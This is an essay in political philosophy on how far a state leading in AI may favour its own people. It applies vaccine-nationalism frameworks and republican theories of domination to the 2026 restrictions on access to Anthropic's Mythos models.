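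A weak state can fairly excuse bargaining for its own people by arguing that every government does so and that one that refused would lose. The same argument is a poor excuse for the leading state, because that state is best able to show restraint and its threats have the most influence on the outcome.

It is harder to say which decisions count as making rules. If one country's companies supply most of the world's AI chips, its export licensing policy works like an international rule for everyone who wants to buy them, even though it looks like an ordinary domestic regulation. Pogge's demand for impartiality might then apply to much of what the leading state regards as its own business.

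### Partiality in a pandemic

Beaton, Tan and colleagues take up the case that Tan's earlier essay had set aside, in which there isn't enough to meet everyone's basic needs. They wrote when COVID-19 vaccines were just becoming available. Rich countries, with 14 per cent of the world's population, had secured 53 per cent of the most promising vaccines, and campaigners expected nine out of ten people in 70 low-income countries to go without one during the following year. The American government had also bought up a three-month supply of the antiviral drug remdesivir. They call favouring compatriots in such conditions "crisis nationalism".

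Beaton and colleagues hold that partiality in a crisis is morally suspect if it denies other countries an equivalent opportunity to obtain life-preserving goods, makes existing global injustice worse, or is possible only because of unfair advantages. Their joint paper is considerably stricter than Tan's earlier essay, which suggested that partiality might be easier to justify in a crisis than in ordinary times because compatriots' basic needs are then at stake too.

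Beaton and colleagues argue that these limits hold whichever defence of partiality one accepts. If favouring compatriots is just an efficient division of labour, whether a state may hoard vaccines depends on the facts. They accept that a poor country with weak hospitals or many elderly people might be allowed to, as part of a global strategy that left fewer people at risk overall, but think a rich country could rarely justify hoarding on these grounds. If partiality is based on shared institutions, people cannot escape their obligations to outsiders by setting up institutions among themselves. The philosophers who defend partiality this way mostly want to show that equality is owed only to fellow citizens, and none of them says that a state may violate foreigners' basic rights to make its own citizens more equal.

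The hardest cases arise if nationality matters in itself. In 2007 David Miller imagined a flu pandemic in which a government has a limited supply of vaccine. He thought the government could treat all its own vulnerable citizens before sending any surplus abroad, even if some foreigners were in greater danger and would get nothing from their own health services.

Beaton and colleagues reply that everyone who defends this kind of partiality, including Miller, treats respect for human rights as a limit on it. They distinguish between failing to help people and depriving them of something. They admit the line can be hard to draw, but they think a rich state that buys more vaccine than it needs deprives other people by blocking their access. Similarly, a leading state that declines to fund foreign clinics fails to help them, but it would deprive them if it bought up the world's supply of memory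 chips for AI tutors in its schools while the clinics were trying to order some.

Even a state that stays within this limit has to make up for the burdens it places on outsiders. Miller himself says that a state which cannot meet foreigners' basic needs because of scarcity must work to end it. Beaton and colleagues suggest suspending vaccine patents so that other countries can make generic versions, or supporting economies that have to stay locked down because they lack vaccines.

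They also require a government to reach its decision by honestly considering both sets of claims, without starting from the conclusion that its own people come first. They give Donald Trump's "America First" doctrine as an example of failing to deliberate this way. A government that does deliberate has some latitude, and we may have to accept a decision we would not have made ourselves.

This last condition is weak on its own, because a government can agonise sincerely and still decide badly, or hold a consultation for show. Beaton and colleagues partly deal with this by treating what a state does for outsiders as the best evidence of its good faith. Suppose the government with $10 billion spent all of it on tutors but published its diagnostic model for anyone to run, waived the patents and paid for computers in the poorest clinics out of other funds. That would be better evidence than a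 minister's speech about how difficult the choice had been. The computers would be necessary, because a free model is of little use to a clinic that can't run it.

### A lead with an unjust history

The condition about unfair advantage is the most troublesome of the three. Beaton and colleagues imagine that unfair economic and political advantages let Canada buy five courses of vaccine per citizen. They say that someone who has more than others because of injustice has no legitimate title to spend the extra as they please, even on friends and family. But almost any rich state's AI lead owes something to past injustice. The wealth that built its universities and laboratories may have come partly from slavery, colonial rule or trade terms it forced on weaker countries. If that disqualifies a state from favouring its own people, the leading state may not favour them even in small ways, such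 as by subsidising tutors.

Beaton and colleagues deny that they rule out all partiality in a crisis. They say that whether it is defensible depends on how states stand in relation to one another, and that in a world with so much unjust inequality it is far from obvious that shared citizenship is decisive. This does not fully answer the objection, because they also say that unjustly advantaged states cannot appeal to their own institutions to justify protecting their members' basic rights at other people's expense. They add that some states very plausibly are unjustly advantaged. Together, these claims allow partiality in principle but seem to forbid it to most of the states rich enough to practise it on a large scale.

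Beaton and colleagues see no great problem if Canada has bought more vaccine doses per head than the United States or Britain, but they are troubled that Canada can buy vaccines when countries like Zimbabwe and Mexico cannot. This suggests that an advantage can be unfair to some outsiders and not to others. An American lead in AI over France or Japan may owe very little to any wrong done to people in those countries, in which case they would have no complaint on this ground. People in a country that a rich state once plundered might have a strong complaint.

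The requirement to offset costs also suggests that a state with an unjust history owes a debt but may still favor its own citizens. Suppose the state's past wrongs raise its fair contribution from $4 billion to $6 billion, and it currently contributes $1 billion. It then owes $5 billion of the new revenue and may spend the other $5 billion on tutors. This seems the most defensible version of the condition, although it makes unfair advantage one more item in the calculation of fair shares, as Tan's rule already implies. The calculation would be very rough, because nobody can say what fraction of a lead in AI models comes from colonial wealth and what fraction from recent investment and talented engineers. The state would still owe the debt, even if its size is hard to measure.

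A lead that a state maintains through unfair rules today deserves harsher treatment than one built on inherited wealth, because the state can stop using threats to rewrite treaties but can't change how earlier generations got their money.

### Whether the middle position is stable

One general worry is that no stable position exists between strong cosmopolitanism and nationalism. If the limits on national loyalty are strict, principles of global justice determine everything important and the nation has discretion only over what remains, while loose limits let each nation decide for itself how much it owes outsiders.

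Tan's model of global justice is luck egalitarian, which roughly means that it treats inequalities as unfair when they result from circumstances people did not choose, such as where they were born. Kathryn Walker's *A troubled reconciliation* (2012) objects that the model leaves too little room for legitimate cultural differences in how peoples understand and value natural resources. Dividing resources fairly requires putting a value on them, and a people that regards a mountain as sacred will not value the lithium under it as a battery maker would. Peoples may also disagree about AI. A people that wants human teachers for its children would gain little from an equal share of computing capacity for tutoring. This is a good objection to measuring shares in chips or any other single resource. It has less force if the leading state contributes money, which the recipients can spend on teachers.

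Walker also objects in *A troubled reconciliation* that Tan restricts collective responsibility so heavily that it becomes unrecognisable and has no practical effect. This matters for AI because a leading state will naturally say that it earned its lead. Suppose one country spent thirty years building a chip industry while another spent the money on palaces. A luck egalitarian can reply that children in the second country never chose the palaces. That is a strong reply on the children's behalf, but if it always prevails, a people's decisions hardly affect its share, and it becomes unclear why self-government matters.

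Tan's view still stops short of strong cosmopolitanism. Once the state has paid what it owes, it may choose the tutors simply because the children are its own. A strong cosmopolitan would also ask whether the same money could do more good elsewhere, and with so many patients untreated, it usually could. Tan (2005), in *Boundary making and equal concern*, adds that the main aims of liberal nationalism do not require any partiality that conflicts with global equality. He lists these aims as individual autonomy and cultural identity, democratic deliberation, and social justice at home. He may be right about the aims, but a people needs money to pursue them, and the larger its fair contribution, the less it would have left.

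Appiah's view is more vulnerable to nationalist abuse. Since he has no formula for weighing loyalty against morality, a government could always decide that its own project mattered enough. The only firm limit is his concession about grave moral concerns, and Miller accepts a similar limit when he says that partiality must respect human rights. They might well approve the same budget, with the same result for the clinics, though they would still disagree about why nations matter.

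So the middle position still holds as an account of which reasons a state may act on, but it is much less useful for settling amounts. Until someone can defend a figure for the fair contribution, two ministers who both accept Tan's rule could disagree about whether the state may spend $9 billion on its tutors or only $2 billion.

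## A measured limit from vaccine policy, applied to scarce AI

The two ministers could settle their dispute if they had a numerical limit. *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (Emanuel, Buchanan et al., 2021), which Tan co-wrote, proposes one for COVID-19 vaccines. Its Fair Priority for Residents framework limits how many doses a government may keep while people abroad are dying for lack of them. The paper does not discuss AI, so the applications to AI below are inferences.

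### How many doses a government may keep

Emanuel and colleagues start by rejecting two extreme views. An extreme nationalist would let the British government bring life in Britain fully back to normal before sending any vaccine to Peru, which by mid-July 2021 had lost almost 200,000 of its 32.5 million people to COVID-19. An extreme cosmopolitan would require Britain to follow a globally fair distribution exactly, even though a government's claim to legitimacy depends partly on protecting its own residents' health.

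Lie and Miller (Franklin Miller, not David Miller) had already sought a compromise in *Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), which relied on COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, to balance the two duties. Emanuel and colleagues object that this leaves unclear how much priority a country could still give its own people after donating to the common pool. Under a rule that let each country reach herd immunity before sharing, the duty to share might never have begun, because new variants had raised the vaccination level needed to about 90 per cent, which was unrealistic in most places.

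Under the framework, a government may at first keep the doses it has obtained for its residents. Cécile Fabre, one of the twelve, explains in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021) that she counts people living in the country illegally as residents. While it vaccinates residents, the government must also take reasonable public health measures, which are those that work, cost little and barely disrupt daily life. Masks in public places and air filters in schools count, but long lockdowns do not. Once deaths have fallen to a non-crisis level with these measures in place, the government must do its part to share doses with countries where people are still dying at crisis rates. The death count includes indirect deaths, such as those of cancer patients who cannot get treatment because COVID-19 patients have filled the hospitals.

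Emanuel and colleagues set the non-crisis level at the number of deaths in a bad flu season. In 2017–18, flu killed about 60,000 people in the United States, or 165 a day averaged over the year. That was 0.2 deaths per 1,000 people and about 2 per cent of all deaths. American authorities ran vaccination campaigns but did not close schools or borders or require masks.

Emanuel and colleagues chose flu as the benchmark partly because it resembles COVID-19. Both are respiratory viruses that mostly kill people who are old or already ill. But they chose it mainly because it marks the point at which a society starts to treat deaths as an emergency. They argue that the degree of harm that justifies extraordinary measures at home also justifies putting residents ahead of people in greater need abroad. Below that level, residents face a risk they normally live with, and the claims of people in an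 emergency elsewhere become stronger.

Emanuel and colleagues do not claim that 60,000 flu deaths are acceptable, and they think governments should perhaps do more to prevent them. But ordinary people can understand the benchmark, and a rich country can hardly call it unfair when it comes from that country's own past conduct. A more principled figure might be the number of flu deaths that would remain if every government did all it should. To calculate it, people would have to agree on what governments should do, and there is no time for that in a pandemic. They would not use the flu benchmark for poor countries, where many flu deaths reflect a lack of money rather than a judgement about acceptable risk.

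They count deaths instead of lost jobs or schooling because death is irreversible, nobody can compensate the victims, and deaths are easier to count in a crisis. They also expect that a country with few deaths can reopen most of its schools and shops.

People can accept the framework for different reasons. Someone who thinks compatriots owe one another more than they owe foreigners can see it as the right balance between loyalty and equality. Fabre, who has strong cosmopolitan leanings, calls it only the "second-best principle". If she could save either a fellow citizen or a stranger from Madagascar from a burning building, she would regard their lives as strictly equal. But she accepts that national authorities are usually best at delivering vaccines, and that a government indifferent to excess deaths at home would lose legitimacy.

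### "We developed it" and other objections

Countries that paid for the science might say they have earned the right to vaccinate everyone at home first. The United States, Germany and Britain, among others, funded much of the basic research for decades and built the trial networks and factories. Without their investment, there might have been no vaccine to share for many more years.

Emanuel and colleagues reply that these countries have already been rewarded. Their companies make the profits, and they get vaccines first, since they are permitted to reduce their own deaths before they share. They also had help from scientists around the world who exchanged viral genomes and test results, from the many countries that hosted trials, and from Chile, which supplied a compound from the quillay tree that several candidate vaccines used. Some countries did contribute far more than others, but largely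 because they could afford to. It would be unethical to allocate scarce livers to patients because they can pay or have donated to liver research, and Emanuel and colleagues think wealth is no better a reason to favor some countries when allocating vaccines.

Fabre adds that Britain's health service depends on foreign staff, whose departure harms their home countries. She also points out that some national wealth came from slavery and colonialism.

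A state that leads in AI would raise the same objection about its models, and some of the same replies apply. Foreigners have helped to build the models. When the American government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the order covered some of the company's employees. Companies also train their models on text written by people all over the world. The credit each country deserves would be even harder to measure than it was for vaccines. According to VaccineNation's *Mpox vaccine prioritisation study*, an earlier vaccine-sharing scheme, the Fair Priority Model, gave no credit for contributions, partly because there was no reasonable way to measure them across countries.

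The comparison with livers works only for goods that people need to stay alive. If a model can keep attackers out of a hospital's intensive care unit, a country's wealth is a poor reason to give it exclusive access. People don't need an AI tutor to survive, so its developer has a better claim to keep the benefits, though Tan would still ask whether the developer's country had contributed its fair share.

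Taxpayers might say they are only getting what they paid for, sometimes by giving up other public services. Emanuel and colleagues answer that a government's ability to raise taxes depends heavily on how rich the country is, so this objection repeats the argument from wealth.

Countries such as Australia and South Korea could complain that the framework ignores the hardship they accepted to keep deaths low. Australia had only three COVID-19 deaths between November 2020 and 24 June 2021. The framework allows such a country enough doses to replace lockdowns with masks and ventilation without letting deaths rise, even though it has no crisis to end. The country may not use further doses to get rid of masks while people elsewhere are dying.

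The last objection is that Canada should not have to give up vaccines for Brazil, whose government had handled the pandemic badly. Emanuel and colleagues point out that Britain, Israel and the United States also controlled the virus poorly at first but then vaccinated people efficiently. Withholding doses would punish Brazilians for failures that had already harmed them. Donors have no duty to send doses that a country would waste, but they can sometimes bypass a bad government. In Belarus, whose president dismissed COVID-19 as a "psychosis", volunteers worked with UNICEF to get protective equipment to medical staff. A leading state could similarly send security fixes directly to foreign hospitals whose government had ignored warnings about their software.

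### Too strict or too lenient

David Miller's flu example would let a government keep more of its supply than Emanuel and colleagues would. Suppose deaths at home have fallen to the flu benchmark but a million vulnerable citizens are still waiting for treatment. Miller would let the government treat them all before sharing, whereas Emanuel and colleagues would require it to start sharing.

Miller's view is appealing because the benchmark still permits 165 deaths a day in a country the size of the United States. Emanuel and colleagues can reply that Americans already tolerate that many flu deaths, but in a normal flu season the government isn't sending abroad vaccine that could have saved those people. A better defence of the benchmark is that the same doses would save more lives in a country where the emergency continues. Even Miller's rule would not have excused how affluent countries acted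 in 2021. Omnia's *Nationalism in Times of Crisis*, which revisits his example, reports that they had bought enough doses to vaccinate their populations twice over.

Democratic politics is another argument for leniency. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Vaccine nationalism* (2021) notes that most people want their government to protect them first, and that democratic governments must respond to this to some extent. Emanuel and colleagues suggest a binding treaty among rich countries, which would give each government a reason to give its voters for sharing, and some assurance that the others will share too.

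Strict cosmopolitans think even the first stage is too generous, because doses should go wherever they would do the most good from the start. Tan's other pandemic paper, by Beaton and colleagues, is also stricter in tone. Beaton and colleagues conclude that vaccine nationalism "exceeds the bounds of acceptable partiality", and they would ask whether unfair advantages put a country at the front of the queue. Emanuel and colleagues agree that partiality must be consistent with background justice, but they leave open how far this requirement restricts it. Both groups can condemn a country that buys ten doses for every resident. Their views are harder to reconcile when a rich country owes its advantage to injustice but keeps only enough vaccine to end its own emergency.

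### Who could use Claude Mythos

Governments and companies faced a similar question about AI in April 2026. Anthropic, an American company, had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers could use the same skill, so the company did not release the model to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. The launch partners it named, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all based in the United States.

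Britain was ahead of other foreign countries in getting access to Mythos. Its government's AI Security Institute had tested the model in April, when Germany's cybersecurity agency still could not, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Anthropic also planned to give British financial institutions access that month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). By mid-May, three large Japanese banks were reportedly due to get it within weeks (Sakamaki 2026, *Japan, US tackle AI cyberthreats as megabanks prepare to access Mythos*).

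On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India, adds 15 other countries* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, names 14 of the countries. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan and South Korea. None is in Africa or Latin America. The new users included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

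Anthropic then released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, for the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the American government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both for everyone. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Preview, but ENISA lost access.

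Two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that day that the company was still working with the government to restore access for other partners in the US and abroad. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

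By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Britain's institute did not get to test it before its launch, although comparable American organisations did. The article also says that British officials feared American companies were becoming protectionist.

The framework would not condemn the early focus on American companies as such. Many of the organisations maintain software that people use worldwide, so their fixes also protect foreigners. For most of the partners that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people at risk is a criterion of need that a strict cosmopolitan could also accept.

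The export order is harder to defend in this way. A Canadian engineer protecting a hospital in Ohio would lose access, while an American living in Toronto would keep it. Emanuel and colleagues, by contrast, give priority to residents whatever their nationality. The government was also worried about misuse, including by military intelligence in China and Russia, and did not claim that Americans needed the models first. Concern about misuse may justify excluding some users, but the order covered all foreigners, including friendly ones.

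ENISA's three-month wait might have been fair if American systems were still in an emergency and there was too little capacity to serve everyone. This is difficult to judge because Anthropic's announcements set no threshold for when such an emergency would be over.

### A thousand audits a month

To illustrate how a threshold could work, suppose a leading state has enough computing capacity and skilled staff to audit 1,000 critical systems a month, such as those that run hospitals and power stations. At home, 9,000 systems need an audit. Auditing the 3,000 most exposed would return the country to ordinary risk, the level of successful attacks it previously tolerated without declaring an emergency.

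The framework would let the state keep all its capacity for three months. From the fourth month, it would have to do its part for countries still in an emergency, even though 6,000 systems at home would still be waiting for audits. A government that gave its own people full priority would keep everything for nine months. A strictly impartial government would rank all the world's systems by need from the first day. If 2,000 of the 3,000 most endangered systems were abroad, only a third of its audits in the first three months would be at home.

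The wait for the other 6,000 domestic systems depends on who else helps. Suppose foreign countries need 12,000 audits to return to ordinary risk. The leading state would take a year to do them all alone, or four months if two other states with the same capacity and no emergency of their own joined in.

The state would also have to use simpler protections first, just as a government must encourage masks while it vaccinates. If it could make 1,000 of its 3,000 most exposed systems safe by installing existing patches or taking machines off the internet, it may keep its audit capacity for itself for only two months.

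Someone would have to decide what counts as ordinary risk, and the leading state has an interest in the answer. Once the emergency had begun, it might announce that it would now tolerate far fewer attacks and so needed 8,000 audits at home. The flu benchmark is harder to manipulate in this way because the 2017–18 figures predate COVID-19. A benchmark for AI should likewise come from records of attacks before the emergency.

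A bigger problem is that the threat may keep growing. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If attackers improve as fast as the auditors work, the state may never get back to ordinary risk, and its duty to share would never begin. The herd immunity threshold had the same weakness. The state could solve this by reserving perhaps 200 of the 1,000 monthly audits for foreign systems from the start. That would delay the return to ordinary risk at home by about three weeks if the threat stayed constant.

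### Where AI differs from a vaccine

Only one person can use a dose of vaccine, but a company can copy a trained AI model at very little cost. A state that refuses to let others have a copy therefore cannot justify its refusal by scarcity. It needs another reason, such as security or the developer's right to be paid.

Computing capacity is more like vaccine, because a chip being used to audit one hospital cannot be used to audit another at the same time. Even the public model was scarce at first. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic would remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when there was enough capacity. In December 2026, the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best closed ones. By the time the state in the invented case had to share, other countries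 might therefore have a comparable model but too few chips to use it widely.

Skilled people are scarce too. Anthropic says the bottleneck in security is now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws that models find. But once someone has written a fix, everyone with the same software can install it. The leading state could therefore begin with software that domestic and foreign hospitals share, and protect both with the same audit. This would reduce the conflict between national priority and impartiality, though not for systems built for a single power station.

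A more serious difference is that access to Mythos 5 can help attackers, because it can exploit the flaws it finds, while a vaccine dose can't be used as a weapon. Emanuel and colleagues already accept that there is no duty to send doses that would go to waste, and they could hardly insist on sending a tool to a government that would use it against its neighbours. But a leading state could find some risk of misuse almost anywhere and use that as an excuse to share with no one.

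The leading state could reduce the risk by keeping the model, auditing foreign systems itself and sending only the fixes. But then its auditors would know where a neighbour's power grid was weak before the neighbour did. They might tell their own intelligence service, which would have a reason to delay the fix.

The number of months a state keeps its capacity is a poor measure of its power over others. A government can also bargain with spare vaccine, but it does not learn how to shut down another country's hospitals by vaccinating its own people. The leading state in AI might stop favouring its own systems after exactly three months, as the framework requires, and still have a list of unrepaired flaws in its neighbours' systems.

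Foreign users also depend on the leading state's permission. By September, ENISA had OpenAI's latest models as well as Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), so it no longer relied on one company. But both companies are American, and the June order to Anthropic had taken effect immediately.

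## What domination between states is, and when a lead amounts to it

A leading state could share its AI capacity on time and in full and still be able to shut down a neighbour's hospitals whenever it liked. We need an account of domination to explain what is wrong with that and how much power over others is too much. The fullest account comes from republican political theory, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome.

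Appiah and Tan come close to this idea, but neither develops it in the arguments considered so far. Appiah's objection to settling things by coercion is about the use of power, and the trade ministry with the one-day clause has never used its power. Tan's idea of dominion does cover unused power, but he introduces it to show that people under it can demand a justification for unequal shares, which leads back to the fair share test. Republican theory can fill this gap without abandoning moral cosmopolitanism, because the theory's best-known defender, the philosopher Philip Pettit, also thinks that states matter only because the individuals who live in them do. Most of the theory is about citizens, employers and governments, so applying it to an AI lead again requires inference.

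### Power that nobody has used

The Romans used the word *dominatio* for a master's relationship to a slave. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) explains that a slave whose master let him do as he pleased was still unfree, because he needed his master's permission for everything. A modern example is an employer who can fire people for speaking out about the government. The employer may let the staff say what they like at election time, but they can do so only while the employer allows it.

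Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, says that one agent dominates another in a choice if it can intentionally interfere in that choice without the other's permission or control. Interfering may mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading the other agent about it, for example with an empty threat. The more easily the agent can interfere, and the less it would lose by doing so, the greater the domination.

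One person can also interfere with another without dominating them. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), a critique of Pettit, gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. If he asks for a drink tonight and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with his choice, but on terms the man set. If the friend kept the key out of irritation, or to protect the man's health against his wishes, that would be domination.

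A country's parliament could make a similar arrangement for AI by asking a foreign supplier to stop the police from using a model for mass surveillance until parliament votes to allow it. The supplier would not dominate the country, even though it would interfere with the police every day. A state can also be dominated without any interference, as the neighbour is by the trade ministry with the one-day clause.

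According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the main disagreements about domination is whether it consists in having a certain kind of power or in exercising it. Even unused power can change what others do. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, gives the example of a state that drops its plan for free health care and cuts public spending instead, because it expects more powerful agents to prefer that. Nobody has threatened the state, so a record of sanctions and ultimatums would not show this influence.

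### When one people is free of another

No one can be free to do everything, since some choices consist in harming others. Pettit therefore requires protection only for the basic liberties, such as speech, religion and choice of work, which everyone can exercise at the same time. Under what he calls the eyeball test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

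He extends the idea to peoples. A people has sovereign liberties, which are the choices that every people could make at once without dominating or exploiting the others. They don't include attacking a neighbour or emptying a shared fishery. So a government that refuses to sell a neighbour an AI system for breaking into other countries' networks doesn't take away anything the neighbour was entitled to. But if the government can dictate how the neighbour taxes companies or runs its clinics, it does take away the neighbour's sovereign liberties.

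Pettit's test for peoples is whether their representatives can talk straight to one another. They may bargain hard, but none should have to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant", and none should be able to speak as a master. The diplomats of the neighbour with the one-day clause clearly cannot talk straight in this sense.

Pettit also gives the firmer objection to colonial rule that Goodin's model lacked. A benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects from one another well enough that they could all pass the eyeball test among themselves. But it would serve them well only because it wanted to, and nothing would force it to continue. Pettit would object on the same ground to a leading state that ran a neighbour's hospitals and tax office, however good the service.

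He thinks it is bad for a state to be under another's power because its citizens lose control of their own government, not because it is bad in itself for the state as an organisation. The citizens can vote out a health minister, but if the minister was only doing what a foreign government wanted, the next minister will probably do it too.

Pettit recommends that countries give aid together, because a people that relies on a single benefactor depends on the benefactor's goodwill. A state that supplied all of a poor neighbour's AI services for free would create this dependence. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore, in *Domination and Global Political Justice*, distinguish this worry from the question of whether shares are fair. A dominating agent with good intentions could bring about a just global distribution, as a kind master may give goods to a slave.

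### Dependence, unequal power and arbitrariness

The neighbour with the one-day clause is an extreme case, and most relationships between states are milder. Lovett (2016), in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, treats domination as a matter of degree. People suffer it to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Lovett's remedies address three conditions of domination. They reduce dependence by giving people more opportunities, unequal power by narrowing the imbalance, and arbitrariness by constraining the powerful with reliable rules.

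All three are present in the neighbour's case. A second supplier would make the neighbour less dependent. If it mined a mineral that the leading state's chip factories could not do without, the two states' power would be less unequal. A court that could block the suspension would make the leading state's power less arbitrary. Each of these changes would help on its own, so the neighbour has several ways to become freer without catching up in AI.

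Lovett also uses the idea to argue that republicans should be cosmopolitans, meaning that duties of economic justice should be about as strong towards foreigners as towards compatriots. Most republicans disagree. They argue that only a state can protect people from domination, and that a state is safe only if its own citizens control it. Citizens, they say, need a fair degree of economic equality among themselves to keep that control. On this view, the duty to help foreigners ends once they have set up a free state of their own.

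Lovett replies that poverty also exposes people to domination directly. Someone who can't otherwise feed a family may accept work in a sweatshop under a boss with arbitrary power, and this may be a reasonable choice. When Lovett was writing, about 300 million people in India lived on less than $1.25 a day, and many were at the mercy of local or foreign employers. The usual republican view gives India little priority for economic aid because it has a working democracy. He thinks our obligation should depend on how vulnerable such people are, regardless of their citizenship.

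Lovett argues that these workers' consent to the terms would be a reason not to forbid the job, but not a reason against offering them something better.

This argument connects the two tests more closely than the example of the kind master suggests. Lovett says that relative inequality can also lead people to accept domination, because the success of the better off raises everyone's idea of what they need. Suppose most countries use AI to clear cargo in minutes. A poor country that still takes three days may lose its trade. To keep up, its government might sign a contract with a one-day clause, which it could have refused ten years earlier. An unequal distribution of AI can therefore produce domination, even though an equal distribution wouldn't rule it out.

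Lovett's claim is about duties of economic justice, and he accepts that cosmopolitans can recognise some special obligations among members of a group. His conclusion therefore leaves open how much weight loyalty to compatriots should have. A moderate cosmopolitan like Tan could agree with him and still let the state favour its own people with what is left once those duties are met.

### Peoples without a representative government

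Pettit's ideal is a world of free peoples, but many people live under dictators. According to Gädeke, Pettit holds that only states fit to speak for their people have a claim against domination by other states. He thinks that outside control over a government that oppresses its people might reduce the domination they suffer, and that defending such a government's independence as an ideal would be "madness".

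Gädeke argues that domination of any state is also domination of its people. Even under a dictator, a people keeps the power to take over the state's institutions and set up a government that represents it. She imagines a small country ruled by a brutal dictator and dominated by a much stronger neighbour. Guerrillas overthrow the dictator and try to build a free state, but they can do so only in ways the neighbour doesn't oppose. The people lacked full power to remake their state both before and after the revolution.

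She also doubts that anyone could justify domination by its good effects. Someone would have to decide whether the effects were good enough, and if the stronger state decides this alone, it is already exercising the power it is trying to justify. Domination is also a lasting relationship, so a state can't use it for a single purpose and then end it. Gädeke thinks interference in an oppressive state can be legitimate, but only under common institutions that themselves prevent domination.

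A leading state might supply the AI that runs a dictatorship's power grid and keep a remote switch, promising to use it only against the dictator. If the dictator fell, the new government would take over the grid, but the leading state would still control the switch. It could promise to give the switch up once the country was democratic, but it would also decide when that had happened. Gädeke's argument seems right here. It is less persuasive against a state that only refuses to sell surveillance tools to a dictator, because refusing doesn't give that state control over anything the people need.

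### Rules and markets that nobody controls

Critics also say that Pettit pays too little attention to domination by structures, such as markets, trade rules and racial hierarchies. Buckinx and colleagues write that people can suffer structural oppression across borders without any single dominating agent, as the unintended, overlapping result of many agents' actions. Pettit holds that, strictly speaking, only agents dominate. But he accepts that structures can make domination easier, and that the best way to stop an agent from dominating is often to change the structure.

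This could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose chips are so scarce that a poor country can buy them only by accepting terms that all sellers copy from one another. No government or company can cut the country off at will, because the country could try another seller. Yet it has no say in the terms and no realistic way to avoid them. By Pettit's definition nobody dominates the country, which seems too reassuring.

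Elena Icardi argues, in a criticism Kolodny discusses in *Replies*, that Gädeke's account of "systemic domination" can identify objectionable inequalities of power of this sort. But the practical difference is smaller than it looks for a leading state. The political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, whom Lovett quotes, say that powerful countries have shaped international institutions to their own advantage almost unilaterally, and that weak states have little choice but to join. If a leading state wrote the rules or could easily change them, an agent with the relevant power exists, even if no official singles out a particular country.

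### Whether every lead dominates

If being able to interfere is enough for domination, every strong state may seem to dominate every weak one. A leading state could always withdraw its services, impose sanctions or attack. Any lead would then fail the domination test, so the test could not distinguish acceptable leads from unacceptable ones.

Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, accepts something close to this. He works out what follows from republicanism without defending it. He thinks stronger states dominate weaker ones, even if they mean no harm, when no authority can punish the misuse of power. This could end only if states became roughly equal in power or a global sovereign protected them all.

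Wood rejects the idea of making states equally powerful. He considers a proposal to give every country fixed defences, such as forts in mountain passes, which would protect it without helping it attack anyone. But modern armies also have mobile weapons such as tanks and aircraft, and much of the research on defending computer networks is just as useful for attacking them, as Claude Mythos illustrates. A country safe from invasion could still give in to an embargo or to a company that threatened to move its factories. Making states equal would require breaking up the large ones, which their citizens would experience as domination.

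He also rejects a voluntary league of nations, because its members could leave and would have no right to coerce one another. He thinks weak members would be like slaves with considerate masters, even if every member behaved perfectly. He therefore recommends a minimal world state that would enforce countries' rights and keep the poorest out of extreme need. It might begin with an alliance like NATO whose members pooled their forces.

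But Wood seems to use a stricter standard for the league than for the world state. He thinks a world state wouldn't dominate its members if they could challenge its decisions through courts, protests and the press. Yet a world state would command the world's largest army, and no higher power could make it obey its own courts. If the chance to contest decisions is enough to keep a world state from dominating others, it should at least help keep a state that is only a few months ahead in AI from doing so.

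Simpson makes a more general argument, that the republican view implies no one can be free from domination. He imagines a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, drawing water from a well that higher castes also use. People have lynched Dalits for this within living memory. Suppose the villagers all sincerely come to reject caste. The man no longer has anything to fear, but only the villagers' convictions stop them from joining together to attack him. Republicans say that a master's good will doesn't make a slave free, so Simpson thinks they must also say that the villagers dominate this man. Everyone who lives among other people is vulnerable to such alliances, including presidents and generals.

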